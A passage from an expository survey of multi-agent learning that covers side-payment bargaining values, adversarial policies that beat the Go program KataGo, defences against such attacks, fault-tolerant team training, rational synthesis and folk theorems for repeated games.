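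The two values are always equal for two agents but can differ for three. In an example from Chen and colleagues, agent 1 decides at each step whether to stay or move, and the others can do nothing. Everyone gets 0 while agent 1 stays. Once it moves, agents 1, 2 and 3 get 1, −2 and 1 at every later step. The discount factor is 0.5.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If agent 1 moves at once, without payments | 1 | −2 | 1 |
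| HS-S | 4/3 | −5/3 | 1/3 |
| Coco-S | 5/4 | −7/4 | 1/2 |

Agent 3 wants agent 1 to move. In HS-S, if agents 1 and 2 join forces against agent 3, agent 1 can refuse to move forever, so agent 3's threat power is 0. In Coco-S, agent 1 can refuse for only one step before the agreement resumes, so agent 3 has a threat power of 0.5 and gets a larger share.

This difference disappears with two agents because their two values determine the only two numbers to track, the joint total and agent 1's threat power. With three agents, there are four numbers to track, the joint total and each agent's threat power, but only three values. (A pair's threat power is the negative of the third agent's.) Different threats can therefore lead to the same values, so a method that passes only the values from one state to the next loses information about long conflicts.

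Coco-S has the practical advantage that it specifies a payment at every step. The agents take the joint action a* with the highest total, and agent i receives

$$p_i(s)=V_i(s)-\Bigl[r_i(s,a^*)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^*)\,V_i(s')\Bigr]$$

where a negative amount means that it pays. The payments add up to zero in every state. Every stochastic game has at least one set of Coco-S values. Chen and colleagues prove that there is only one for any two-agent game and for three agents with two states, and they conjecture the same for all finite games.

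### Payments in the experiments

In one test, three agents are locked in a room. If two of them hold a lever, losing 1 each, the third can leave through the door and collect 10. Both methods give each agent a third of the net total of 8, or 2.67, so the agent at the door has to transfer 3.67 to each of the others.

In a grid game where agent B starts closest to its goal, the other two agents pay B to wait while they get into position. Over the whole game, each of them pays 32 under HS-S and 44.2 under Coco-S. The two methods usually gave the same ranking of the agents by strength, but not always the same gaps between them. Correlated-Q, a method for learning equilibria without payments, failed to converge in most of the games.

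Chen and colleagues also tested their sampling method in a game with 12 agents. They drew 3,000 coalitions at random instead of going through all 4,096.

| | Exact time | Time with sampling | Largest error in an agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 160 seconds | 101 seconds | 0.33 |
| Coco-S | 386 seconds | 240 seconds | 0.13 |

Sampling cuts the time by less than 40%, which is a modest gain for an approximate answer, but it should save far more in games with more agents.

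### What enforces the payments?

Chen and colleagues assume that the agents take the agreed actions and make the agreed payments. But in the locked room, the game ends as soon as someone goes through the door. That agent has 10, owes 7.33, and no longer needs the others. If the others expect it not to pay, they won't hold the lever.

Paying in advance doesn't prevent cheating, since the agents at the lever could take the money and let go. In longer games, agents can settle after every step, which limits how much anyone can steal at once, and the threat of future punishment may keep them honest. In the last step, they need someone outside the game to hold the reward and deduct the payment before releasing it. The message protocols of Abraham and colleagues can't replace this outsider, because they reproduce a mediator's advice but not its control over money.

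Learning agents may also fail to form profitable coalitions. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a game in which three agents each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If one agent always chooses the same action, the other two could get 1/2 each by both choosing the opposite. But whichever switches first gets nothing, so independent learners ended up with 1/3 each.

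Hughes and colleagues then let the agents offer each other contracts, first binding ones and later ones the agents enforced by punishment. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than those without. In the three-agent game, though, the pair's gain comes entirely from the third agent, who drops from 1/3 to nothing. A reliable system for contracts and payments would be just as useful to a coalition that wanted to break a wider agreement, so designers have to decide which contracts the system will enforce.

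### Does it pay to become dangerous?

In the example where agent 1 can stay or move, agent 2 pays 5/3 under HS-S, and agent 1 gets more than it could earn by moving. Agent 2 is paying to limit the harm agent 1 could do. In the 12-agent game, three agents can each veto a change that benefits most of the others, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents can demand payment for not using the veto.

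Agents also pay to gain this kind of power. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, agent D pays the other three to move away from a shared goal. D can then threaten to take that goal and end the game, so the others have to pay D to stay where it is while they approach their own goals. The payments redistribute reward without reducing the total, which the agreed actions still maximize.

Waste becomes likely when agents can prepare before they reach an agreement. Suppose the two agents who would get 6 and 4 can each buy a weapon beforehand. It costs 1 and adds 4 to its owner's threat power. Their final payoffs are:

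| | Agent 2 doesn't buy | Agent 2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 doesn't buy | 6, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Agent 1 buys | 7, 2 | 5, 3 |

Buying is the dominant strategy for both agents. When both buy, the balance of power stays the same and each has 1 less, so a rule meant to support cooperation has created a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement made early enough to cover the purchases would avoid the waste, but the payments would still depend on what each agent could have bought.

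Basing the payments on guarantees instead of threat power wouldn't remove this incentive. If two agents can earn 10 together and each can guarantee itself 3, splitting the remaining 4 equally gives them 5 each. If agent 1 becomes able to destroy everything agent 2 earns, agent 2's guarantee drops to 0. Agent 1 then gets 3 plus half of the remaining 7, or 6.5. This rule can be worse, because it rewards a threat no matter how much agent 1 would lose by carrying it out, while threat power counts only the damage beyond agent 1's own loss.

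Designers could leave certain harmful actions out of the calculation, so that agents aren't paid for being able to take them. But an agent that can still take those actions may reject the proposed payment and demand more. Limiting what agents can do to each other before they negotiate is more reliable.

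## How do trained agents fare against opponents trained to beat them?

For a small game, a computer can work out exactly what a strategy guarantees. Nobody can do this for a neural network that plays Go or drives a simulated car, so researchers estimate the guarantee by training an opponent whose only goal is to beat the network. They first freeze the network so that it stops learning, which lets the opponent use standard single-agent methods to look for the most damaging counter-strategy. Then they record how badly the network does. Littman tested his soccer players this way in 1994.

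The quantity they want is the agent's exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game with value V*, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

$$V^* - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

This is zero if σ secures the value of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the exact figure can be computed for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

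A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. If two Go players draw colours at random, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning. If an attacker wins 97% of its games, its victim's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. If the attacker wins only 10%, the victim may still be highly exploitable, because training may have missed a better attacker.

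### From simulated robots to Go

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced this kind of attack on deep reinforcement learning, with simulated robots as the victims. The attacker could only act in the world it shared with the victim, and couldn't tamper with what the victim saw or did. According to Wang and colleagues, attackers in such environments can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions, and the victims were below human level. Much stronger agents might not have had the same weakness.

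Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. It can also search ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

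The attackers started with random networks and could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They could also run a copy of KataGo to predict its replies. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and repeated the training. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

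| KataGo's search per move | Early passing blocked? | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 97% |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% |

Training the ring attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, while both attackers play Go badly and lose to amateurs. The attackers must therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by being stronger players. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page about the project, lists five other strong programs that are also vulnerable.

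The passing attacker also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Against KataGo with eight visits, it won 15% of its games when it predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, and 88% when it also simulated the search. KataGo was the same in both tests, so anyone who had tried only the first attack would have thought KataGo fairly safe.

Some idealised forms of self-play converge in theory to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But in practice, a program that plays only itself fixes the weaknesses its copies happen to find, and KataGo's self-play did not push its copies to play as strangely as the attackers did.

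### Three defences that failed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect Go programs. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of training games from positions that arise in the ring attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but further training with 8% as much computation as the defence raised that attacker's win rate to 92%. Another ring attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

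KataGo also had an unrelated weakness. It sometimes gave away two stones needlessly, in a sequence that relied on taking one back, even though the rules against repeating a position forbade the recapture. An attacker that set up this situation won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

The next defence alternated training between the two sides. For nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But the last attacker still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, and its training took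 less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, which KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used. Convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board, so they might misjudge a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new program was vulnerable even to the original ring attack.

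The researchers ruled out the network type as the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play instead. The attacks that beat the defended programs were mostly variations on the ring, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside it. A person who understands one variation can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately.

The arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, and a better defence may exist. But both kinds of extra training stopped working well once somebody trained a new attacker, so a defender who tests only against known attacks will overestimate a system's safety.

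### The same gap in smaller games

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reported a similar result for a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The paper trained only one such opponent per agent, so another attempt might beat either agent more often.

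Some games are small enough that an exact solver can check an agent's moves, so no attacker is needed. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses such solvers for Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar. The paper distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position). An agent can win often and still make mistakes in positions its usual opponents never reach, which are the positions an attacker looks for.

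### Clever attack or lost teammate?

An attacker can damage a cooperative team without a sophisticated strategy. Li and colleagues (2023) trained one member of a team to influence the others into making bad choices. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the team may have failed simply because it had lost an ally. In their experiments, making one member act at random could greatly increase the team's failure rate.

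A control experiment in which one team member does nothing can separate the two explanations. Suppose a team succeeds in 95% of its normal runs, in 60% when one member does nothing, and in 40% when a trained attacker controls that member. Losing a working teammate then accounts for 35 points of the drop, and the attacker's choices account for another 20. Without the control, a reader could attribute all 55 points to the attacker's choices.

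*When Actions Disappear* (2026) uses a similar control for a different attack, in which an adversary takes away some of a player's options. The paper tests this in a family of simplified poker games. In a game with 50 states, a trained adversary had 2.2 times the effect of one that removed options at random. In a game with 5,531 states, it had 4.8 times the effect, so random interference accounts for a smaller share of the damage in the larger game. The victims didn't recover with more training.

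Another approach is to forbid pointless sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, allow the attacker only strategies that would be a best reply to some possible partner. Here is a game similar to their example, with two robots carrying a bed:

| | Partner takes lift 1 | Partner takes lift 2 | Partner drops the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
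| Victim takes lift 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim takes lift 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted attacker always drops the bed. The victim learns nothing, because it would have failed with either lift. But dropping the bed is never a best reply, so the restricted attacker must choose a lift. If the victim always takes lift 1, the attacker takes lift 2, which shows that the victim can't cope with a sensible partner with different habits. A victim that chooses between the lifts at random averages at least 0.5 with any partner who meets the restriction.

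To train such attackers, Lauffer and colleagues give each one a practice partner. The attacker tries only to do well with this partner, while the partner learns to teach the attacker, through its own behavior, habits that will hurt the victim. In a zero-sum game, the restriction on the attacker changes nothing, since harming the victim is already in the attacker's interest.

The restriction suits a designer who worries about unfamiliar but well-meaning partners. But it would hide the danger posed by a hijacked robot that drops beds, or by the compromised members that Sun and Wang study.

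### Harm from bystanders

Peng and colleagues avoid the lost-teammate problem by leaving the team intact and adding neutral agents. These bystanders take no part in the victims' task but can affect what happens in their shared environment. A coalition's guarantee treats bystanders as part of the complement, like everyone else outside the coalition. A team that trains only against its official opponents may never learn to deal with them.

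The bystanders don't know the victims' goals or strategies. They learn from whether the victims failed at the end of each episode, and a second network estimates which moments contributed to the failure. Peng and colleagues tested them in the video game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator:

| Test | Victims' success rate without attack | Success rate with trained bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
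| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These figures don't show how much of the effect came from what the bystanders learned and how much from their simply being in the way. Separating the two would take a test with untrained bystanders. Comparing two training methods helps a little. In the battle between eight marines on each side, bystanders trained with an older kind of reward cut the victims' success rate by about 20%, while those trained with the new method cut it by about 80%. Skill must explain much of that difference. On a harder map, both groups of bystanders cut it by about 90%, so the victims there may have been fragile enough for almost any interference to defeat them.

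In one StarCraft test, retraining the victims against the bystanders raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. A defence called PATROL did better in the one-against-one battle, with success rates of 82% under attack and 98% otherwise. But the rate under attack fell to 38% after the attackers retrained and changed their density.

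### Failures without an attacker

A team can also fail because its members have learned different expectations. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such failures by comparing the agents' predictions. Each agent trained with Q-learning estimates the total reward it can expect from its best action. If the agents share one reward, these estimates should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate for a situation is 100 and its teammate's is 20, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

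For a starting state s, the method adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Bigl|\max_{a}Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(s,a)\Bigr|$$

Agents that see only part of the state use only the part they see. The tester first measures D in 25 sample episodes and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile, then runs only episodes whose starting state has a D above that threshold. This saves time when simulations are slow, because D can be calculated without running the episode.

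Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in roughly the worst 5% under random testing. In one task, an agent that can speak but not move has to guide another to a landmark. When the two agents had trained separately, the results were:

| Test method | Failures | Episodes run | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting states | 1,250 | 25,000 | 5.0% |
| Random, filtered by disagreement | 491 | 4,310 | 11.4% |
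| Evolutionary search | 2,691 | 25,000 | 10.8% |
| Evolutionary search, filtered by disagreement | 1,008 | 4,444 | 22.7% |

The filter isn't always useful. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no difference, because the starting positions hardly affected the result. In a task where three agents with a shared network have to cover three landmarks, filtering random tests lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%, and unfiltered evolutionary search was far better. The filter also worked poorly on some half-trained agents, whose estimates weren't yet reliable.

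A low reward doesn't show whether the agents miscoordinated or one of them played badly. The agents may agree and both be wrong, so a small disagreement isn't evidence of safety. The method is best used to decide which tests to run first. It requires access to the agents' internal estimates, which their developers have but outside testers may not.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, another method that takes little compute. It searches for a varied set of game situations in which agents do badly, without training an attacker. Like a trained attacker, it can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain.

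### Steering an agent that is still learning

All these tests freeze the victim. An agent that keeps learning might adapt to an attack, but an opponent who knows how it learns can exploit that too. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study agents who repeat a one-round game. The learner keeps an estimate q for each of its actions and usually picks the action with the highest one. After receiving a payoff u, it updates only the action it just used:

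$$q \leftarrow q + \alpha\,(u-q)$$

Suppose they repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent 0. The learner's estimates are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which are its payoffs when both agents cooperate and when both defect, and α is 0.05. If its opponent then defects, the learner's estimate for cooperating falls only to 2.85. The opponent would have to defect 22 times in a row to bring it below 1, the estimate for defecting.

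A patient opponent does better by defecting every other round. The learner's estimate for cooperating then settles at around 1.5, still above its estimate for defecting, so it almost always cooperates. The opponent averages 4 per round and the learner 1.5. The learner tries defecting too rarely to learn that it would score higher.

To find the best manipulation in general, Arslantas and colleagues treat the learner's estimates as the state of a new stochastic game. A manipulator who knows the payoffs and learning rule and sees every action can calculate these estimates exactly. With a single manipulator, the new game is a Markov decision process. The estimates can take infinitely many values, so Arslantas and colleagues round them to a grid and prove a bound on the resulting error.

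In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time. When a manipulator replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, and the manipulator's average payoff was 0.205, compared with 0.104 for the Q-learner it replaced. In a zero-sum game with four actions per player, the manipulator earned 0.534, compared with 0.447 for a Q-learner in the same position.

Manipulation can also help the learners. In a three-player game where everyone had the same goal, replacing one Q-learner with a manipulator raised each player's average from 0.159 to 0.240, because the manipulator steered the other two towards better choices.

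The manipulator in these experiments knows more than most real opponents would. Arslantas and colleagues intend it as a benchmark for what less informed opponents might achieve. Still, if designers freeze an agent, it can't correct a weakness that an attacker has found. If they let it keep learning, others can influence what it will do next, and theoretical results show limits on how well it can learn against an adversary.

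### Practising for breakdowns

Designers who expect some agents to fail can train the team to cope with it. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called MARTA. A program called the Switcher monitors the team and chooses which agent malfunctions and when. An adversary then controls the faulty agent while its teammates learn to work around it. This training changes only what the agents tend to do, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions whatever the agents have learned.

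An opponent that could cause a fault at every step might make the team too timid to do its job. The Switcher therefore pays a cost c for each malfunction. If Q(s, a) is the team's expected total after joint action a, the value of state s is

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\max_{a}Q(s,a),\;\; c+\min_{i,\,a_i}\,\max_{a_{-i}}Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})\Bigr\}$$

The first term is the team's best result without a fault. The second is its best result after the most damaging fault in a single agent i, plus the cost. If the team could get 10 without a fault and 7 with one, the fault is worthwhile for the Switcher at a cost of 2, since 7 + 2 is less than 10, but not at a cost of 4. Designers can instead give the Switcher a fixed number of faults and include the number remaining as part of the state, as Grover and colleagues do with disturbances.

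Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to standard learning algorithms in three environments with malfunctioning agents. Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Task | Algorithm | Score without MARTA | Score with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a traffic junction | VDN | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Crossing a traffic junction | QMIX | −54.2 | −48.2 |
| Collecting food together | VDN | 0.94 | 0.97 |
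| Collecting food together | QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Chasing a target | QMIX | 395 | 480 |
| Chasing a target | MADDPG | 267 | 298 |

At the traffic junction, the Switcher learned to cause most of its faults at the crossing, entrances and exits, where a single failure could block many cars. But MARTA did worse than the ordinary algorithm in a food-collecting team of two. Mguni and colleagues explain that losing one agent halves the team's capacity, so the remaining agent can do little to compensate.

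The paper proves that MARTA converges to a joint strategy that is a best response to the worst faults the Switcher can cause. The proof allows only one faulty agent at a time and a finite total number of faults. It covers learners that store their estimates in a table or calculate them as a weighted sum of fixed features, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

The formula also lets the healthy agents choose their actions after the faulty agent has chosen its own. If they all act at once, as the hospital robots do, the true guarantee may be lower. In the one-round matching game, for example, a healthy agent that sees its faulty teammate pick left can pick left too, but one that has to guess will sometimes be wrong.

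Mguni and colleagues measured how well their teams handled malfunctions that followed preset rules, such as acting at random or favouring the actions with the lowest estimated value. They didn't freeze the finished teams and train new attackers against them, the test that all three defences in Go failed.

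## When is planning for the worst case too cautious?

Researchers trained most of the attackers in those tests to do harm, but most agents have other goals. The goal of the kitchen's robot, for example, is to deliver soup. If the pharmacy's two robots treat it as an enemy, both sides may miss gains that neither could secure alone.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the game repeats forever with γ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs, where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An agent can guarantee itself a total of 10 by always defecting, while two agents who always cooperate get 30 each. An agent could instead play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. It would then get 30 with a cooperative partner and never less than 9, just 1 below the guarantee from always defecting, because a hostile partner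 can exploit it only in the first round.

Crandall (2014), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, measured the cost of such caution in three longer games. In one, two agents share a limited electricity supply, and some valuable tasks are possible only if the other agent holds back. Another is a version of the prisoner's dilemma with many states. In the third, agents take turns choosing blocks and do well by alternating who gets the best set. Ten algorithms played each other for 500 rounds per pairing. The table shows three algorithms' average payoffs per round:

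| What the algorithm does | Electricity | Prisoner's dilemma | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns which of several strategies works with this partner | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| Plays its maxmin strategy | 17.29 | 9.75 | 5.77 |
| Assumes that its partner will help it | 17.83 | 9.75 | 10.00 |

Agents that always trusted their partners did only slightly better on average than agents that always suspected them. But these averages depend on which partners were included, and Crandall included none trained to do as much damage as possible.

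### Assuming that the others are rational

Synthesis means constructing a strategy automatically from a description of what it should achieve. Adversarial synthesis looks for a strategy that works whatever the other agents do, as ATL and PATL formulas require. Rational synthesis assumes that the others pursue their own goals and looks for a set of strategies that none of them would want to deviate from.

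*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) showed how agents can learn such strategies without knowing the transition probabilities. Each agent has a temporal goal, such as reaching an exit without a collision, and a minimum probability of achieving it. Its payoff is its actual probability of success. The strategies should form a 0.05-equilibrium, meaning no agent could raise its probability of success by more than 0.05 if it alone changed strategy. One chosen agent must also reach its minimum, but the others may miss theirs.

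One of their test games is a stag hunt, in which two agents choose 20 times between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 4 to each agent if both hunt it, but an agent that hunts it alone gets 0. The goal is to hunt the stag together twice in a row and then make matching choices until the end. Neither agent can guarantee this with any probability above 0, since the other can always hunt hares. Adversarial synthesis would therefore find no solution, but the trained pair succeeded in every test episode.

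The learning method uses reward automata, which are small programs that read each step and record only what matters for the goal. For "reach the exit without ever colliding", the automaton needs three states: not there yet, reached without a collision, and collided. Once there has been a collision, it stays in the third state. The agent sees the automaton's state alongside the game's, and gets a reward of 1 if the episode ends in the second state and 0 otherwise. Its average reward therefore equals its probability of success, so extra deliveries can't make up for a collision. Discounting can distort this if episodes end early, because with γ = 0.99 a success at step 256 counts for only 0.08.

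### What the tests certify

After training, Adalat and colleagues freeze the strategies and run 1,000 new episodes. With 95% confidence, the true probability of success lies within this distance of the observed rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.043$$

An observed rate of 0.95 is therefore enough to certify any minimum up to about 0.907, regardless of how the agents learned. But the certificate covers only episodes in which every agent follows its frozen strategy.

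Adalat and colleagues only estimate whether the agents would keep to those strategies. They train each agent further while the others stay frozen, and add up the improvements they find. This search can miss a profitable deviation, just as a trained attacker can miss a weakness. With 32 test episodes and two agents, the estimate also has a sampling margin of error of about 0.52, or roughly ten times the tolerance of 0.05.

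The table gives average results over five training runs, with each agent's required minimum in brackets:

| Game | Probability of success | Estimated gains from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Guard keeps one intruder from a goal | Guard 0.979 (0.1), intruder 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
| Guard keeps two intruders from a goal | Guard 0.011 (0.5), intruders 0.975 each (0.1) | 0.008 |
| Guard tries to catch one intruder | Guard 0.000 (0.3), intruder 1.000 (0.5) | 0.000 |
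| Guard tries to catch one of two intruders | Guard 0.030 (0.05), intruders 0.969 each (0.8) | 0.002 |
| Collect a coin of your own colour first | 0.507 and 0.503 (0.4) | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | 1.000 each (0.9) | 0.000 |
| Pick an apple without being shot | 0.817 (0.8), 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) | 0.206 |
| Claim a resource first | 0.923 (0.25), 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

Every agent reached its minimum only in the coin game and the stag hunt. In most of the other games, when one agent succeeds another fails, so assuming rationality gains little over planning for the worst case.

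The third game also shows that the stability estimates can be unreliable. Adalat and colleagues calculate that the guard's minimax probability of catching the intruder is about 0.13, so the required probability of 0.3 is impossible in any 0.05-equilibrium. But the trained guard never caught the intruder. A best reply would have caught the intruder with probability at least 0.13, so the learned strategies weren't a 0.05-equilibrium, even though the search found no gain from deviating.

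Adalat and colleagues prove that one learning method, Nash-Q, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but Nash-Q finished only the stag hunt within the 96-hour limit.

### When the others don't behave as expected

Even an exact equilibrium protects an agent only while the others play their equilibrium strategies. In a single round of the stag hunt, hunting the stag is an equilibrium strategy worth 4 if the partner does the same, but 0 if the partner hunts the hare by mistake. Hunting the hare is worth 3 regardless, so the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt it too.

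The partner's goals may also differ from those the designers assumed. If a hare is worth 5 to the partner, the partner will leave the hunt, and the equilibrium the designers expected never existed. An agent can lie about its rewards to cause this mistake. Agents may also break an equilibrium by deviating as a group.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) takes a middle position by assuming that each opponent does whatever is worst for the player with probability ε and otherwise plays a best reply. In the stag hunt, if the partner would otherwise join in, hunting the stag is worthwhile as long as ε is below 25%. Designers still have to choose ε, and a wrong choice can do as much damage as a wrong assumption about goals.

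### Using the worst case as a threat

Agents who meet repeatedly can use worst-case play to make cooperation last. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The threat works if cooperating forever is worth at least as much as a lone defector's 5 followed by 1 per round:

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ge 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which means that γ must be at least 1/2.

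The folk theorem generalises this. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) states that agents in a repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs in a Nash equilibrium if each agent gets more than its minmax value and γ is close enough to 1. If an agent deviates, the others hold it to its minmax value from then on. The worst-case calculation determines this punishment, though nobody has to carry it out in equilibrium.

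*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the result to games with changing states. According to *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009), the main condition is that no single agent can prevent the game from reaching any of its states. Patient agents then face nearly the same possible payoffs and punishments wherever they start, so a deviator can't escape punishment by moving the game to a safer state.

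A permanent change in the game can remove the threat of punishment. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-round game can be the first step of a stochastic game that then moves to a final state forever. If that step is a prisoner's dilemma and nothing the agents do afterwards matters, they cannot punish a defector. The threat also disappears in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Both agents defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

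Agents also have to notice deviations. Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove a folk theorem for agents who see only public signals of each other's actions, as long as the signals can reveal statistically who deviated. Until the game returns to its starting state, the agents follow a plan that depends only on the state. They then choose how to treat each other based on what they saw along the way. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues independently proved a similar result in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2009).

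The theorem allows a huge range of outcomes, including mutual defection, and gives no reason to expect a good one. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (de Cote and Littman, 2008) gives a fast method for two agents that aims to divide the gains above each agent's guarantee equally. In Crandall's electricity game, this method earned 33.3 per round with a copy of itself but only 12.8 with the five weakest algorithms. The method makes threats but doesn't learn, so it does badly with partners who don't respond to threats.

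With three or more agents, those punishing a deviator may need to randomise together in a way the deviator can't predict. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that agents with limited computing power can do this using public-key encryption. This makes it possible to find an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game in polynomial time, although earlier work had suggested the problem was intractable.

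### Risking only what the opponent has lost

An agent that thinks it has found a weakness in its opponent could switch to a best reply. But if it has misjudged the opponent, that reply may be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out. Safe exploitation limits this danger by having the agent start with its maxmin strategy and risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

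Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors for 1 point per round, and an agent that chooses too late loses the round. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. If the opponent is late once, the agent is 1 point above its guarantee. If it then suspects that the opponent favours rock, it can play paper for one round without falling below the guarantee. Even if the opponent was setting a trap and plays scissors, the agent only drops back to 0. The agent could also play paper with probability 0.1 and otherwise choose at random, which risks an average of only 0.1 points per round.

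An agent can't safely risk what it won by luck. Suppose it plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors and chooses at random in the first. In the second, it plays paper if it won the first and chooses at random otherwise. An opponent who knows this can play scissors whenever the agent won the first round. The agent then averages 0 in the first round and −1/3 in the second, so it falls below its guarantee of 0.

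*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents a learner that secures at least the minimax result, minus a negligible loss, and still exploits weak opponents. In one test, the opponent played its minimax strategy but chose at random in 5% of rounds. A standard low-regret learner steadily lost money to this opponent, while the new learner steadily won. Against weaker opponents, the new learner's caution sometimes delayed its gains.

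Safe exploitation needs a reliable figure for what the agent can guarantee itself, which is unavailable for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) instead uses the worst result of the agent's own approximate strategy as the floor. This makes the method more practical but lowers the floor.

The method also can't start cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who each wait for the other to make a mistake will defect forever, because cooperating first would risk part of the guarantee.

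### Enforcing equal payoffs

Tit-for-tat does take that first risk. Over an endless series of rounds, it also ensures that both agents get the same average payoff, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner can therefore raise its own average only by raising the other agent's as well.

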